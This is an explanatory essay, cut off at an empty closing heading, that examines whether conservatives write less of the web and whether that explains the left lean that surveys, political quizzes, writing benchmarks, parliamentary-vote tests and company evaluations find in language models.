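# Does the web underrepresent conservative views, and does that make language models lean left?

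## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Large language models are the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn mostly from text that companies collect from the public web. Most of the major chatbots still lean left on politics, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Here, a model has a political lean if it consistently favours one side's positions or arguments on some stated test.

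One explanation for why language models lean left is that conservatives write less of the text on the web, so a model that learns from that text takes on the views of the people who write more.

### Who makes the claim

The most prominent statement of the claim is in Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), which announced the release of Llama 4 on April 5, 2025. Meta conceded that all leading models had leaned left on debated topics and attributed this to "the types of training data available on the internet." The announcement gives no evidence for that explanation. Meta also reported that Llama 4 answered with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3, but didn't say what change in training achieved this.

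Outsiders can hardly check what is in the training data. The *Meta Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gave Meta a score of zero on disclosing which public datasets it had used most. Meta had described its data as a mix of publicly available data, licensed data and information from its own products.

American conservatives blame different things for what they see as a leftward lean in language models. Luis Cornelio of the Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press, blamed training on left-wing outlets in KTRH's *Mainstream AI Models Being Called Out For Leftwing Bias* (2026). Cornelio wants developers to use more diverse sources, so the complaint is more about how they select text than about who writes it. Frank Filingeri, a telecommunications worker and part-time writer, compared AI to a mirror in RealClearPolitics' *The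 Algorithmic Tilt* (2026). In Filingeri's view, it reflects news outlets, elite universities and online encyclopedias that have drifted left for decades. Byrne Hobart comes closest to the pure form of the claim in Capital Gains' *LLMs Will Probably Lean Left Regardless of Who's Right*, which begins with who chooses to write for a living.

The claim about training text is often mixed up with a separate complaint about the sources chatbots consult. Dan Schneider, also of the Media Research Center, told Fox News in May 2026 that chatbots rely disproportionately on left-wing media for their answers. The story's main example was a set of replies about a current Senate race, in which the chatbots cited recent news coverage. A chatbot could favour left-leaning outlets when it looks things up even if its training text were balanced, so evidence about citations does not settle the question about training.

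The claim is widespread, including outside the political right, but most people who make it have not examined a training corpus. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argues that the lean is unsurprising because a plurality of training data comes from Reddit and Wikipedia. However, general web pages make up the largest part of the open corpora examined in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025). Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) also traces much of the bias to training data, and adds that much of that data is in American English. Academic papers tend to offer the idea at the end, as an interpretation of test results. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) calls training data the likely cause, and *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language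 Models* (2025) calls it one possible explanation.

### How developers make a model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developer assembles a training corpus, a very large collection of text, and trains the model on the single task of predicting what comes next in a piece of text. Meta's training data for Llama 4 held more than 30 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words and, in this case, also pieces of images and video.

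A language model given the unfinished sentence "When she inherited the farm, she had to pay the" assigns a probability to every possible next word, perhaps 30 percent to "estate", 10 percent to "death" and a tiny probability to each of thousands of others. American opponents of the estate tax call it the "death tax". If the training text continues with "estate tax", training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make "estate" slightly more probable. This adjustment involves no judgment of whether the tax is a good idea. If "estate" appears three times as often as "death" in such places, the model will end up giving it roughly three times the probability. But the same model should give "death" a higher probability after a paragraph of a Republican speech.

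Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text in whatever voice the text so far suggests. A base model makes a poor assistant because it may follow a question with more questions instead of answering it.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can talk to. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In the next stage, preference training, people or other models rate answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the higher-rated ones. Often a reward model trained on such ratings scores the answers. Direct preference optimization instead trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a reward model.

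The training stages differ greatly in size. Ceron and colleagues studied OLMo 3, a model whose training data are public. Its main pretraining corpus is 4.05 terabytes and its fine-tuning set is 3 gigabytes, less than a thousandth as large. The fine-tuning set may still have a large effect, because it comes late in training and consists of examples of how to answer.

A lean could enter at any of these stages, or later. *AI Transparency*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, lists scraped web text and Wikipedia as one route, the hired workers who rate answers as another, and the system prompt (hidden instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's question) as a third. The claim about who writes the web concerns only pretraining.

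### Four links

For the claim to hold, four things have to be true:

1. Conservatives write less of the public text on the web.
2. Collecting and filtering that text keeps the gap or widens it.
3. The finished training corpora therefore hold more left-leaning than right-leaning text.
4. That imbalance causes the lean in the models' answers.

Researchers can test each of these four conditions separately. All four must be true for the explanation to hold, but if one is false, models could still lean left for other reasons.

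If surveys found that conservatives post, blog and comment as much as their numbers would predict, there would be no authorship gap for language models to inherit. But if a few prolific people write most of the political text, the share of conservatives who ever post is a poor guide to how much text conservatives write. Text by a conservative also need not express conservative views. For example, a Republican dentist's page about root canals adds no political content to the corpus.

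A gap among writers could also shrink before their text reaches the corpus. Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and developers then apply quality filters, which are rules or small models that decide which pages to keep. Publishers can also block crawlers, the programs that collect pages. Pressing Issues' *Biased and Bogus Sources Are Powering AI* describes a study in which far-right sites were nearly 80 percent accessible to AI crawlers and center-left outlets less than 40 percent. Taken alone, that would tilt the collected news to the right. Filters could reverse that tilt, as could licences that developers buy from publishers who block their crawlers.

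To measure whether the finished corpora are skewed, researchers sort a sample of documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral, then divide the number of left-leaning documents by the number of right-leaning ones. A ratio of one or less would refute the claim. A higher ratio would be consistent with it but wouldn't prove that conservatives write less, because the skew could also come from what developers licensed or discarded.

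The hardest part of the claim to establish is that the imbalance in web text causes the lean. Ceron and colleagues found that the political stances in training documents correlate strongly with those the models express, but they call the result "associative rather than causal". A stronger test would train otherwise identical models on different political mixes of text. If the models' answers hardly differed, the imbalance could not be causing the lean. The claim would also fail if base models answered evenly and the lean appeared only in post-training. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) presents a similar rival account, in which the lean follows from the aims of alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended. Another possibility is that the evidence on some questions favours the answer that the left happens to give. Writers and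 models could then both arrive at that answer because of the evidence, and the number of writers on each side would not matter much.

### What "left", "right" and "conservative" mean in this research

Ceron and colleagues had language models sort the documents. Their instructions define the left category as documents with a clear bias toward "Democratic/progressive" viewpoints, and the right category as those with a clear bias toward "Republican/conservative" ones. Cues for the left are terms such as "estate tax", "corporate welfare" and "pro-choice", and support for social programs, regulation and social justice. Cues for the right are terms such as "death tax", "job creators" and "pro-life", and support for lower taxes, deregulation and traditional values. "Estate tax" is also the tax's legal name, so a neutral guide for executors would use it on every page. The classifier weighs the whole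 document, which should limit errors from cues like this.

Most studies of political bias in language models use American party labels. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier studies focus largely on US contexts. Convenience probably explains much of this, since the best-known chatbots are American and so are the ready-made measures, such as the Pew Research Center's political quiz and AllSides' ratings of news outlets.

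Political labels mean different things in different countries. To measure what models themselves favour, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from European voting advice applications, which are questionnaires that match voters with parties. One of the policy areas is "liberal economic policy", which means free markets and privatization. Support for it counts as right-wing, though an American reader would expect "liberal" to mean left-wing.

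Researchers can use parliamentary votes to measure political lean without relying on US labels. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, 2026) compared models' votes on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions with the parties' actual votes. The models were left-leaning or centrist there too, so the lean is not just an artefact of American definitions.

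A single left-right scale also fails to capture many combinations of views. Someone can want strict immigration rules and generous state pensions, or low taxes and gay marriage. The American pairing of free markets with traditional values is one combination among several. In *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?*, Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2017) used surveys from 99 nations and found that culturally right-wing views go together more often with economically left-wing views than with economically right-wing ones.

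For this reason Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, score economic and cultural statements separately. For each side's statements they compute

bias = (agree − disagree) / (agree + disagree + neutral)

and then combine the two:

total = (bias for right − bias for left) / 2

The total runs from −1, fully left, to 1, fully right. Suppose a model agrees with 60 of 100 left-wing statements, disagrees with 20 and stays neutral on 20. Its bias for the left is 0.4. If it agrees with 30 of 100 right-wing statements and disagrees with 50, its bias for the right is −0.2, and the total is −0.3. A model that agreed with everything would score zero, which is consistent with the paper's position that a model arguing for both sides has no ideology to measure.

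Whether a model is rated left or right can depend on the scale. When Brookings researchers tested Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, it had moved noticeably to the right on the Political Compass, a two-dimensional quiz. On Pew's one-dimensional quiz, it was rated an "establishment liberal". The claim about the web also depends on the scale. If the people who write most are socially liberal and favor free markets, their text would underrepresent socially conservative views and overrepresent free-market conservative ones.

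### Underrepresented compared with what?

A group is underrepresented only relative to the share it ought to have by some standard, and people often don't state the standard. In August 2025 the Media Research Center (MRC) published a count of licensing deals between five AI companies and media organizations, in NewsBusters' *MRC Warns Trump Admin* (2025). AllSides had rated 39 of the 97 entries. The MRC counted 21 of these as left or leaning left, two as right, and 14 as center. (Those add up to 37, and the 59 percent that the MRC reports for the left would match 23 outlets, not 21.) The MRC's president, David Bozell, objected that the companies deal with left-leaning outlets over ten times more often than with right-leaning ones. His objection assumes that the shares should be equal, and the count doesn't account for how many outlets of each kind exist.

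The size of the shortfall in conservative content depends on the baseline. Ceron and colleagues labelled 94 of the most visited US news outlets by whether each had more left-leaning or right-leaning articles, and found that 74 leaned left and 20 leaned right. In OLMo 3's main pretraining corpus, 84.6 percent of the documents from these outlets came from the left-leaning ones. The right's share is about 35 percentage points below an equal split, but only about six points below its share of the outlets, 79 percent of which lean left. A conservative could fairly answer that the dispute is about the mix of outlets itself.

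Other possible standards also have problems. The share of the population that holds conservative views is a natural standard, but it is unclear which population to use for a model with users worldwide. Voters are easier to count, but counting only them leaves out everyone who doesn't vote. *Capital Gains* compares chatbots with their users, who are on average to the right of the chatbots. Expert opinion is another possible standard, and *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* suggests that training text partly reflects an academic consensus that aligns with progressive views. A corpus that mirrored the public would give more room to doubts about human-caused warming than one that mirrored climate scientists. It is much less clear that experts should set the proportions for views on how high taxes should be. Ceron and colleagues decline to recommend giving every opinion equal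 room, since that could include defenses of Nazism.

The choice of baseline affects whether conservatives count as underrepresented on the web and whether a corpus counts as skewed. It does not affect whether the corpus makes a model lean left. If a corpus has two left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, any effect on a model's answers is the same whatever the ratio should have been.

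## How far do current models lean left?

In June 2026 the Washington Post put a set of political questions to six AI models. It sorted the answers by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both. According to The Decoder, every model gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones, but by very different margins:

| Model | Developer | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
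|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 80% |
| V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 70% |
| Arya | Gab | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 7% |

GPT-5.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, gave a right-only answer once. Its answers favored higher taxes on the wealthy and single-payer healthcare. They also opposed the death penalty, as did those of DeepSeek's model, though most Americans have supported it for decades. Gemini gave both sides 93 percent of the time. Grok gave more right-only answers than any other model, but even more left-only ones. Its answer on trans rights was right-only and matched Elon Musk's position. The right-wing social network Gab says it built its model, Arya, on "conservative principles", but half of Arya's answers were left-only.

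Wulfsohn (2026) reported in the Fox News article *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds* that ChatGPT showed left-leaning bias 80 percent of the time. That figure comes from a short list of contested questions, which are unlike most of what people ask a chatbot. The reported percentages are consistent with a list of about 30 questions, so classifying one answer differently would change a model's score by about three points. The count also misses answers that mention both sides but still favor one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since, so the table describes models as of mid-2026.

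### Asking Americans of both parties

The Post modeled its questions on a 2025 study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They asked 24 models from eight companies 30 questions on topics such as school vouchers, birthright citizenship and the death penalty. Members of the public then compared the models' answers head to head and judged their slant. 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

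Harrison (2025) reported in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. They saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times as strong as in Google's, and the second strongest in xAI's. The perceived slant of Google's and DeepSeek's models was, on average, statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

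Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven, so it is hard to dismiss the result as conservatives seeing everything as left of them. The two groups largely agreed on the direction of the slant, but not necessarily on whether the answers were fair, since a Democrat can recognize an answer as left-leaning and still think it correct.

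Hall concedes a weakness in ratings like these, which is that people may see an accurate answer as slanted or an inaccurate one as neutral. The choice of questions limits this problem, because many depend more on values than on facts. For example, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba produced an answer in favor of abolishing the death penalty because it gives people no second chance. The answer didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. Respondents saw it as left-leaning, which they could do without disputing any fact in it.

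Hall reported a later round in *AI's Political Architecture*, covering the major models released by late summer 2025. Gemini was again the exception. Grok now had the strongest left slant, and Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models compared.

The ranking of the companies varies much more between tests than the direction of the lean. Grok was the most left-slanted model in Hall's late-2025 ratings but had the second-lowest share of left-only answers in the Post's test. DeepSeek was neutral in Hall's ratings but had the second-highest share in the Post's test. Some of the change must come from new versions of the models, but the methods also differ. The Post sorted answers by the arguments in them, while Hall's respondents reacted to the whole answer, including its tone.

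### Political quizzes

Much of the earlier research tested models with quizzes written for people. The popular Political Compass Test has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The respondent must choose strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives a position on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. The test is cheap to run and easy to repeat, but few people talk to chatbots this way.

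Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, showed that language models' results on the Political Compass Test depend heavily on the set-up. They found 12 earlier papers that had given the test to language models, ten of which had instructed the model to pick one of the four options. Without that instruction, four of the ten models they tested never gave a usable answer, and even the model that answered most often failed to give one about a quarter of the time. In a sample of these unusable answers, 63 percent gave arguments for both sides. Forcing a choice had therefore made models take sides when they mostly wouldn't have otherwise.

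Small changes of wording also changed the scores. Röttger and colleagues asked for the model's opinion in ten ways that meant the same thing. GPT-3.5's economic score moved from −1.5 to −3.2 when "state your opinion" replaced a question about how it "perceives" each statement, and its social score moved even more. Joe Biden and Donald Trump were closer together on the same chart than those two GPT-3.5 results. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Its answers flipped in this way on 23 of the 62 statements.

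The multiple-choice format may also have exaggerated the economic lean. Röttger and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and a model from the French company Mistral write short texts, such as blog posts, taking a clear stance on each statement. On about a third of the statements, the models mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in writing, and the reverse never happened. On economic statements, at least two-thirds of the changes went from left to right. This suggests that some of the left-wing score came from a habit of agreeing. An earlier test by Hartmann and colleagues also suggests this, since GPT-3.5 looked much more centrist when they reversed the meaning of the statements. Faulborn and colleagues use a formula that cancels out such a habit.

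The direction of the lean was more consistent than its size. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings, and GPT-3.5 also stayed there with the reversed statements. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test on similar grounds, citing David Rozado's finding that models lean the same way on many different questionnaires. But different questionnaires can share a flaw. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) warns that such tests have their own biases and that choosing from fixed answers is unlike normal use. Methods that don't use questionnaires therefore provide better evidence for the direction.

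### Writing tasks

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) built *IssueBench* from real conversations with chatbots. They took 212 political issues and 3,916 templates for writing requests, such as "write a blog about [issue]". They worded each issue neutrally, positively and negatively, which makes about 2.5 million possible prompts, and ran 636,000 of these on each model. Another language model then rated each response on a five-point scale from entirely favorable to entirely unfavorable. It often confused "entirely" with "mostly", but it almost never mistook a favorable text for an unfavorable one.

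Even with neutral wording, the models were surprisingly consistent. GPT-4o-mini took the same side in most of its texts on 111 of the 212 issues. Some of these issues are uncontroversial, such as domestic violence, which it wrote against. But almost all its texts on gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions were in favor, and Americans disagree about both.

For 20 issues, the researchers could compare the models with Democratic and Republican voters on iSideWith, a website where volunteers answer political questions. They scored each group of voters and each model's texts by the share in favor minus the share against, on a scale from −1 to 1. The models were closer to Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues. Their average distance was 0.27 from Democrats and 0.77 from Republicans. On same-sex marriage, Republicans scored −0.24 and every model scored above 0.9. On the death penalty,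 Democrats were almost evenly split, while the models scored around −0.5, to the left of both parties.

Scores like the last one are better evidence of which party a model is closer to than of how extreme it is. Members of a party disagree with one another, while a model tends to write much the same essay every time. A model with a mild preference would therefore score close to 1 if every essay came out mildly favorable. The volunteers on iSideWith may also not represent voters in general, and the 20 issues may not represent American politics.

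Users can usually get a model to argue the other side if they ask. When prompts described the issues as bad ideas, GPT-4o-mini wrote mostly unfavorable texts on 93 percent of them, though it often added a point for the opposing view. Across models, stronger default stances were harder to shift.

### Votes in parliament

A researcher who picks 20 or 60 statements can bias the result by choosing certain ones. Chen reduced this risk by using all the Dutch motions from a set period, along with thousands from Norway and Spain. Chen gave the models only the part of each motion that proposes an action, without the arguments for it, and required them to answer "for" or "against". For the Spanish motions, they could also abstain.

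In the Netherlands, the models' answers most often matched the votes of left-wing parties such as the Socialist Party, and least often those of the far-right PVV and Forum for Democracy. The order was similar in Norway and Spain. A tendency to answer "for" could explain part of this, since it raises a model's agreement with whichever parties support the most motions.

Chen also used the votes to place the models on the scales political scientists use to rate parties, where the models looked more moderate. In the Netherlands, they scored close to the center on both economic and cultural issues, and on cultural issues they were closer to the Christian Democrats than to the progressive parties they often voted with. But a model that votes inconsistently will tend to score near the middle whichever way it leans, and several of these models showed considerable uncertainty in their votes.

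A second experiment is more convincing because it changed only the name of the party behind each motion. Most models supported a motion less when the prompt attributed it to a right-wing party, and this effect was strong in GPT-4o mini in all three countries. Support for motions attributed to left-wing parties rose in some models, but less consistently.

Rewording the instructions changed some individual votes, mostly in the smaller models, but left the overall pattern intact. The main limitation is the age and size of the models Chen tested, which were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and a group of small open models. A Danish study covers some of the most widely used models, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, though it used a questionnaire written for candidates in Denmark's 2022 election. The models came out centrist or left of center, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers*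 (2026).

### How OpenAI and Anthropic score themselves

Two of the companies have published their own measures. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) starts from the principle that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. An automated grader scores each answer for five faults, which AI News and MediaPost describe as belittling the user's view, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side where several deserve mention, and refusing to engage.

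OpenAI found its models close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and moderately biased on emotionally charged ones, according to a summary in the Civic Tech Field Guide. GPT-5 scored 30 percent lower for bias than earlier models. The score combines five faults, each of which can favor either side, so a low score doesn't show whether the remaining bias leans left.

In November 2025, Anthropic described a method that uses pairs of prompts requesting the same help, one from a left-leaning perspective and the other from a right-leaning one. A grader checks whether the two answers are equally thorough and engaged. It separately checks whether they acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refuses. The test has 1,350 paired prompts on 150 topics, according to Stephen's Lighthouse's *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests*. Two Claude models scored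 94 and 95 percent for even-handedness, compared with 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4, according to *Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness*.

Anthropic's test and the Post's measure different things. GPT-5 scored 89 percent on Anthropic's, and seven months later its successor, GPT-5.5, gave left-only answers to four in five of the Post's questions. In Anthropic's prompts the user has already taken a side, and a high score means that a conservative gets as much help as a progressive. The Post counted which side a model's answers favored when the user had not taken one. An assistant could therefore write an excellent case for school vouchers on request and still argue against them by default.

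Hall objects that companies shouldn't grade their own models, and that AI grades often differ from Americans' judgments of the same text. Anthropic did check its grader, a Claude model, against GPT-5 on 250 prompts. The *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two differed most on Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

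Other evidence suggests that models are poor judges of slant. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), models classifying news articles often labeled neutral ones as left-leaning. They recognized 19.2 percent of far-left content and only 2 percent of far-right content.

The companies also have customers to think about. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "woke AI", requiring that chatbots from companies doing business with the government be free from political bias. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) noted that the order's definition of bias favors the government's own position on contentious issues, including diversity programs. A model that gave equal room to both sides of the argument over diversity programs would do well on Anthropic's test but might still not satisfy the order. The White House budget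 office had until November 20, 2025 to tell agencies how to buy models that meet the order's standards of "truth seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Anthropic published its scores a week before that date, and Fortune (2025) discussed them in the context of the administration's campaign.

By mid-2026, political pressure had done little to shift most chatbots. Brookings tested seven and found that, apart from Grok, they had not moved much in response to the change of government in Washington. The Decoder drew the same conclusion from the Post's results.

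### Where the lean is weak, and whether Chinese models share it

The size of the lean depends heavily on the developer. In the Post's test, the share of left-only answers ranged from 7 to 80 percent. The lean also depends on the instructions. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that simply asking for neutrality made answers look significantly less left-leaning, particularly to Republicans. The large figures therefore reflect default behavior, and a user or developer can easily reduce the lean.

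The lean also varies by issue. Respondents in the 2025 study saw no slant in Gemini 2.5's answers on 21 of the 30 topics, a left slant on six and a right slant on three, according to Entrepreneur's *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*. In IssueBench, GPT-4o-mini was almost always neutral on the ethics of abortion, and it was also neutral on genetic engineering and the effects of social media. Its most one-sided favorable writing was about social justice and the environment. Sakhawat and colleagues found that closed models, which users can reach only through the company's service, are markedly more progressive on cultural questions than models whose weights anyone can download.

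Chinese models mostly lean left too. DeepSeek's V4 Pro came second in the Post's test, and in IssueBench both DeepSeek-v3 and Alibaba's Qwen were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on most of the 20 issues. The main evidence against this is that Americans rated DeepSeek as neutral in 2025. The Chinese models differed most clearly from the others on China. They were often neutral about internet restrictions there, which the other models criticized, and they mostly wrote favorably about China's political system.

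Apart from that, the ten models in IssueBench took very similar stances, which suggests a common cause. Shared web text is an obvious candidate, but developers also train models on one another's outputs, and many have similar aims in post-training, such as making the model fair and kind. Every model in these tests had been through post-training, so the results can't separate these explanations. Gemini's results show that a lean in web text, if there is one, need not reach the user. Google trained Gemini on the web too, but it argued only for the left in 7 percent of its answers.

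## Why might conservatives write less of the web's text?

American elections are usually close, so if liberals write far more of the web than conservatives, the reason must be something other than how many of them there are. Byrne Hobart gave the fullest explanation in his July 2026 Capital Gains essay on why language models will probably lean left. He attributes the gap to temperament, arguing that conservatives choose lives that leave less public text behind and that their politics takes fewer words. The commentator Richard Hanania has argued since 2021 that liberals read while conservatives watch and listen. A third explanation is that college graduates do most of the writing and have moved left.

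### Why a small difference is not enough

Hobart first rejects the simpler idea that progressives are brighter and that a well-informed model therefore agrees with them. In the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, the two sides' verbal scores differ by about a fifth of a standard deviation. On the SAT, the American college entrance test, that is like the gap between 1030 and 1075. If two colleges had those average scores, Hobart writes, people would expect the higher-scoring college's graduates to do slightly better in life, but not to be overrepresented nearly everywhere by an overwhelming margin.

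A short calculation supports Hobart. Take two groups of equal size whose scores follow bell curves of the same width, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. If a profession admits only people who score at least t standard deviations above the overall average, the higher-scoring group outnumbers the other by

P(Z > t − 0.1) / P(Z > t + 0.1)

where Z is a standard normal variable.

| Cut-off (t) | Higher group above it | Lower group above it | Ratio |
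|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 46% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 18.4% | 13.6% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.9% | 1.8% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.19% | 0.10% | 1.9 |

Even in a profession that only one person in 700 could enter, the ratio stays below 2 to 1. The actual ratio is much higher in some writing professions. *Diversifying the Academy* cites surveys in which left-leaning professors outnumber right-leaning ones by 3 to 1 in economics and by 10 to 1 or more in history and English.

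A small difference in temperament, such as a slightly stronger wish to write or a slightly weaker wish for a high salary, also can't produce a ratio of 10 to 1 in a single step. Hobart answers that selection happens repeatedly, as people choose a career, then what to cover, then what to read. If each step favored liberals by 1.5 to 1, four steps would give about 5 to 1 and six would give about 11 to 1. But the ratios multiply like this only if each step sorts people by something that the earlier steps did not.

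Chinoy and Koenen (2024), in *Political Sorting in the U.S. Labor Market*, matched online résumés to voter records for 34.5 million people. Democrats and Republicans tended to choose different colleges, majors, occupations, industries and employers, and each choice separated the two groups somewhat further. Keskintürk (2026), in *The Politics of Aspiration*, studied 9.5 million first-year college students and found more overlap between these choices, with college and major accounting for most of the political differences in the careers students wanted.

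Chinoy and Koenen also tested whether mild preferences could produce political segregation between workplaces. In an experiment with job advertisements, the typical Democrat would give up 2.9 percent of salary for a job whose ad stressed liberal values, and the typical Republican would give up 2.4 percent to avoid one. A simple economic model built on these preferences produced about as much segregation as the real data contain. That segregation is modest, since workers' colleagues are only 10 percent more likely to share their party than people drawn at random from the local population.

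### Careers and families

Hobart illustrates the career argument with a student who has a gift for tax. The student could become a tax lawyer, or a journalist who exposes how the rich avoid tax. A conservative who wants children and a house in the suburbs will probably choose law, because a journalist's pay buys little in New York. The lawyer may publish a few notes on corporate spinoffs, while the journalist writes for the public throughout their career.

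In the AAUP's *Rethinking the Plight of Conservatives in Higher Education*, Matthew Woessner, a Republican political scientist, describes research he did with April Kelly-Woessner on why fewer conservatives than liberals want to pursue doctorates. He had expected to find that hostile professors put conservatives off doctoral study. Instead, conservative students were about as satisfied with college as liberal students and had similar grades. They cared more about a comfortable salary and time for a family, and less about writing original works. Much of the gap in doctoral ambitions remained unexplained.

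Keskintürk's results suggest that Hobart's story fits well-off students best. Among students from the richest families, conservatives rated high earnings as more important than liberals did by 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 among students from the poorest. These ratings date from 1989 and 1990, but the pattern makes sense, since a student with family money can more easily afford to take a badly paid job that suits their politics. Law is a less convincing example for Hobart to use, because Chinoy and Koenen found the legal profession distinctly Democratic.

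Conservatives might also write less because editors and colleagues keep them out. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Self-Selection and Ideological Imbalances in Academia* points out that self-selection and discrimination can operate together. Woessner suspects that left-leaning reviewers look harder for flaws in conservative papers. Woessner also cites a study of 494 books with an ideological thesis, which found that only 2 percent of those from Harvard University Press had a conservative or classically liberal perspective, but nobody knows how many such manuscripts the press received. If exclusion were the main cause, the gap between liberal and conservative writing should be much wider in academic books than in blogs, which anyone can start.

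### Does proposing change take more words?

Hobart's second argument is that people who want change have to write more than people who are content with things as they are. Someone content with supermarkets has no reason to write about them, but someone who wants the city to run grocery stores has to describe the plan, defend it and explain why it would be cheaper. Similarly, few Americans wrote against gay marriage in 1986 because almost nobody was proposing it. Opponents started writing only after advocates had made their case, and had to argue on the advocates' terms.

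Party platforms offer a rough test of whether conservatives write less, since both parties write one for the same occasion. The Republican platform was longer in seven of the eight elections from 1988 to 2016, according to The American Presidency Project archive's word counts, and the Republicans wrote about 258,000 words in total to the Democrats' 152,000. The Los Angeles Times (2016) reported that some Republicans complained about how bloated their platform had become. But in 2024 the Democrats wrote 42,203 words and the Republicans 5,201. Some of the Democrats' length came from attacks on Donald Trump, according to Roll Call's *Unconventional party platform heavy on partisan attacks* (2024), so replying to the other side can take a lot of words too.

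Party platforms are a weak test of who would write unprompted, because party committees have to produce them. But they do show a problem with equating conservatism with contentment. American conservatives often want change, such as school vouchers or the closing of a federal department, and progressives often defend existing programs, such as Social Security. Hobart's argument is about people satisfied with the way things are, who may be on either side.

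The point about framing also has exceptions, such as "death tax", a term used by opponents of the estate tax. A researcher could measure how common these exceptions are by using a large collection of dated text to trace, issue by issue, which side's terms the other side adopted. Hobart gives only examples, without counts.

Hobart's last argument is that much conservative judgment takes place in families, congregations and workplaces, where people raise a child well or show subordinates what a good boss does. They don't write it down, so a model can't learn from it. This is plausible, but it is the hardest of Hobart's arguments to test because nobody can measure how much judgment goes unwritten. Social workers and nurses also exercise judgment that never reaches the web, and some conservative institutions produce a great deal of writing. Hobart mentions English common law, the Talmud and Catholic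 doctrine, in which each generation interprets old rules for new cases and adds to the text.

### College graduates

In *Contra Hanania On Partisanship*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander responds to Hanania's claim that liberals dominate institutions because they care more about politics. Alexander offers education as another explanation. He draws on the economist Thomas Piketty, who found that in the 1950s both the richest and the best-educated voters in most Western democracies favored the right. Educated voters have since moved left. If two coalitions have the same number of voters but one has most of the graduates, that one will staff most of the universities and newspapers, even if both sides care equally about politics.

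Alexander doubted that political differences between education levels were big enough to explain a liberal lean in the web's text. Most journalists have a bachelor's degree and no further degree, and in Piketty's data only 51 percent of people with that level of education voted Democratic. If that group wrote the entire web in proportion to its votes, the text would be split almost evenly. Hobart's figures also leave part of the lean unexplained, because only 31 percent of people with postgraduate degrees have consistently liberal views, compared with 5 percent of those who did not finish high school.

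Alexander guessed that graduates of more selective colleges lean further left, and that people in liberal professions then become more liberal to fit in. Chinoy and Koenen found that 58 percent of graduates of a dozen elite universities were registered Democrats, compared with 41 percent of other college graduates, which supports the first guess. Their data give less support to the second, because workplace influence accounted for only about a fifth of the link between workers' politics and their workplace's, and people who already belonged to a party hardly changed.

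The education argument can explain a change in the lean over time, which a fixed difference in temperament can't. *Reading/TV, Podcasts, and Elite Human Capital* (Hanania, 2025) notes that the Republican presidential candidate won most white college graduates as late as 2012. If education is the main cause, American political writing from before then should be more balanced than writing from the past decade. Alexander noted that the argument has trouble explaining the 1950s, when wealthy and educated people leaned right but there were still many socialist professors and newspapers.

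### Reading and watching

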